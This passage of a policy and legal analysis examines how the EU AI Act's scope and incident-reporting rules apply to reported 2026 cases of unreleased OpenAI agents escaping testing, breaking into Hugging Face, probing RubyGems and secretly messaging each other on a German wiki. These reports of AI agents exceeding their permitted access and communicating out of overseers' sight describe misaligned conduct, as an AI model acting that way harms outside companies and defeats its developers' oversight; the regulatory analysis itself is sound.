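Recital 97 partly fills that gap, though a recital can't override the articles. Its exception for internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission could cite this against a developer that keeps its best model for its own staff. But the same recital excludes models used before release for the *sole* purpose of research, development and prototyping. The Commission would therefore have a much stronger case if OpenAI's staff had also used the research model for ordinary work, such as writing the code of its products.

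The last argument is that the incidents had effects in the EU. It is the strongest argument politically, since the public expects the authorities to act when a model attacks European companies, but the weakest legally. An impact on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, so such effects help to show that a risk is serious enough to fall under Article 55. But Article 2(8) has no exception for tests that harm someone in the EU, and breaking into a European company's systems does not amount to placing a model on the market.

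### What the Commission says

The Commission's public statements have been inconsistent. In September, it gave Soares the lifecycle reading without any condition, saying that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model".

In October, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a provider experiences a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. In mid-October, an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

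The practical differences are easier to see with Aldine, the invented company:

| What happens at Aldine | If only release counts | If the whole lifecycle counts | If effects in the EU count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tests an unreleased model in a badly isolated environment, without an escape | No breach of the Act | Possible breach | No enforcement |
| The unreleased model escapes and harms only an American company | No breach of the Act | Possible breach | Probably no enforcement |
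| The unreleased model escapes and disrupts hospitals in the EU | No breach of the Act | Possible breach | Enforcement |
| A model already on the EU market escapes from a new test and disrupts hospitals in the EU | Possible breach | Possible breach | Enforcement |

The September statement describes when providers have duties. The October statements could describe when the Commission will use its limited staff to enforce those duties, in which case they are compatible with the September one. An authority may reasonably concentrate on cases where someone has been harmed.

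But the official said that the Act *becomes* enforceable after an escape, which sounds more like a claim about the law than about priorities. That would be an odd rule, because a duty to assess risks makes sense only if it exists before an accident. Aldine would have to run its test without knowing whether the Act applied, since that would depend on where the model went afterwards.

If the Commission has to defend a decision in court, it would do better to rely on the released models and the text about development than on the comparison with a virus. Under the present wording, it would find it hard to win a case against a provider over a model that the provider never sold, never used for ordinary work and did not derive from a released model.

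### When a provider must report an incident

The duty to report incidents raises the same problem of scope, among others. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes the template the Commission published for these reports in November 2025 and says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

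The Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a few listed harms, such as a death. The list doesn't mention hacking, so an intrusion alone does not count as serious. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined.

The Code of Practice is more helpful here. It sets deadlines for the first report and gives serious cybersecurity breaches a category of their own:

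| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

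The time to report runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the provider can't wait to finish its investigation before reporting. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

These deadlines apply only to signatories of the Code. A provider that has not signed, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but it could argue that an intrusion without lasting damage is not a serious incident under the Act.

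### Hugging Face: reported in time, as far as is known

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Unauthorised access to another company's systems by hundreds of agents is clearly a serious cybersecurity breach, so the Code gave OpenAI until 25 July to send its first report.

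Commission officials told journalists on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express. If so, OpenAI informed them by 21 July, a day after it discovered its incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI also sent the AI Office a formal report, but the report's date is not public. If OpenAI sent it within a few days of the first contact, it met the deadline.

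It is less certain whether the Act required the report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI could have objected that the definition covers only incidents involving an AI *system*, though agents with tools and instructions are arguably a system even if nobody sells them. It could also have objected that the harm was not on the Act's list. Whether it was probably depends on how much damage Hugging Face suffered or whether the attackers reached personal data. OpenAI reported the incident anyway, so neither point had to be decided.

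OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended. The Code's reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report later than one that notices at once. Poor monitoring may breach other commitments, but it doesn't make the report late.

### RubyGems: no report

Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, reported that it closed the site to new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. It is not established how many of those files came from OpenAI's agents. The independent researchers who published the story on 11 September said the agents had also tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

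A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Soares describes this as a failure to submit a report that the Act requires. Saying that the Act requires a report goes further than the spokesperson's reported statement, because it assumes that the incident was serious in the legal sense.

Under the Code, whether and when OpenAI had to report depends on what harm its agents did and when it became aware of their role. If it first became aware when the researchers published their account, a report on a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article. A report on serious harm to property would have been due on 26 September, eight days after the article. If the agents did nothing worse than collect public information, OpenAI owed no report. If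 its staff had known since the summer, any deadline would have passed long before the article appeared.

A four-day suspension of new registrations is not an irreversible disruption, so the two-day deadline almost certainly didn't apply. An attempt to exploit a security flaw would be more serious, but a failed attempt may not be a breach. OpenAI's position is defensible if its account of the facts is accurate, but much weaker if the researchers are right. A provider that can't confirm what its agents did also has little basis for saying that nothing serious happened.

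Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets the duty narrowly and reports only its worst incidents. A more cautious company would have sent a short first report and corrected it later, which takes little effort.

### The German wiki and misalignment without damage

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki. Euractiv wrote that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, relying on Reuters, states that Regnier confirmed a report had arrived. Both accounts appear to draw on the same Commission comments, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Next Web's account is probably right, because it names its source and quotes him as saying that the Commission remained in contact with OpenAI "beyond the incident report". Regnier would not say when the report was sent, which matters because OpenAI's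 leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it publicly.

It is also unclear which rule the report fell under. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage, so the wiki fits none of the Code's categories well. But agents that nobody had allowed to communicate were exchanging hundreds of messages a day, which is the sort of early warning sign a regulator would want to hear about.

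OpenAI admitted that neither it nor other AI developers had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with further cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had already signed one standard, the Code, but agrees that the Code doesn't cover misalignment that harms nobody. The simplest fix would be a separate duty to report escapes and near misses, with a longer deadline and no need to prove harm.

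A better definition would not help with incidents that providers miss. Outside researchers found both the wiki and the RubyGems case. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. She said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

### From voluntary briefings to planned proceedings

The Commission's dealings with the two companies began informally, before it had any powers over them.

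| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic each brief the Commission before going public |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first general requests for information to leading developers |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies specific questions |
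| 24 November | Both companies' replies arrive |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings |

The October entry is the hardest to classify. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the requests as part of an investigation into the hacks and reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. But Virkkunen named neither company in her speech in Dublin that day (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The subjects she listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were the same as those of the August requests.

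In November, Virkkunen gave journalists in Lisbon a clearer account. She said the companies had answered the first, general requests, and that on the previous Friday, 6 November, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves (ECO). Bloomberg, however, dates the questions about the breaches to October.

KultureGeek counts two requests to each company. The simplest explanation is that the AI Office sent a general request in August and a specific one in November, and that Euronews connected the August request with the incidents because it covered secure environments. The AI Office may also have contacted the companies informally in October. Virkkunen's account is the most reliable for the November questions, since she is responsible for the AI Office and spoke within days of the event.

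The November questions covered the number of incidents, the models involved and where the EU was affected. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. Virkkunen said she had seen individual incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

In December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

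Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is better than the one about effects on the EU market because the Commission would only have to claim that the company had failed to assess a risk covered by Article 55(1)(b), not that an escaped agent had been placed on the market. The Commission would still have to address Article 2(8) for the models that were unreleased at the time.

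The companies also have a defence based on the dates. The attack on Hugging Face ended about three weeks before the Commission's powers began on 2 August. The duties in Article 55 already applied, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct that ended before the Commission could impose fines. A failure that continued after 2 August would be easier to punish. For instance, if OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident, its silence in mid-September was part of the breach.

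A fine also would not prevent the next escape, and the Commission's most drastic measure, withdrawing a model from the market, has no effect on a model that was never on the market. Pandit told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is now using another. He suggested that regulators specify the safeguards they expect, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has solved the safety problem. The Commission could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to commit to such safeguards and make the commitments binding, which would probably do more good than a long dispute about Article 2(8).

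### Legislative gaps

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, warned of "legislative gaps". They argued that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans unprotected. They also criticised the EU for shelving planned AI liability rules. The Commission rejected the claim, and Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose".

Regnier's answer does not really address the members' objection. They were concerned about the period before a loss of control, and he pointed to enforcement after one that affects the internal market. The gap is small if the Commission stands by its September statement. But if it will act only after damage in the EU, as its official said in October, the members are largely right about the practical result, whatever the legal position.

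Benifei's own position is more favourable to the Act than the joint warning. He told AFP that the Act had correctly anticipated rogue agents, and told Soares that the AI Office already has the powers it needs over dangerous models on the EU market. He mainly worries that the office lacks the staff and political backing to use them. He also wants clearer rules that make irresponsible conduct expensive for companies.

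The complaint about liability is stronger. The Act lets the Commission fine a provider but does not compensate anyone whose systems an agent has damaged. The EU's Product Liability Directive helps only partly, because only individuals can claim under it, which excludes companies such as Hugging Face. Gori also notes that manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that the product left their control against their will. He asks whether a developer should only have to say that it didn't want an escape, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent one. Victims can still sue under national law, but they would have to show what went wrong inside a test that only the developer can fully reconstruct.

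The Commission may also be reluctant to act. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and he could cite formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as further examples.
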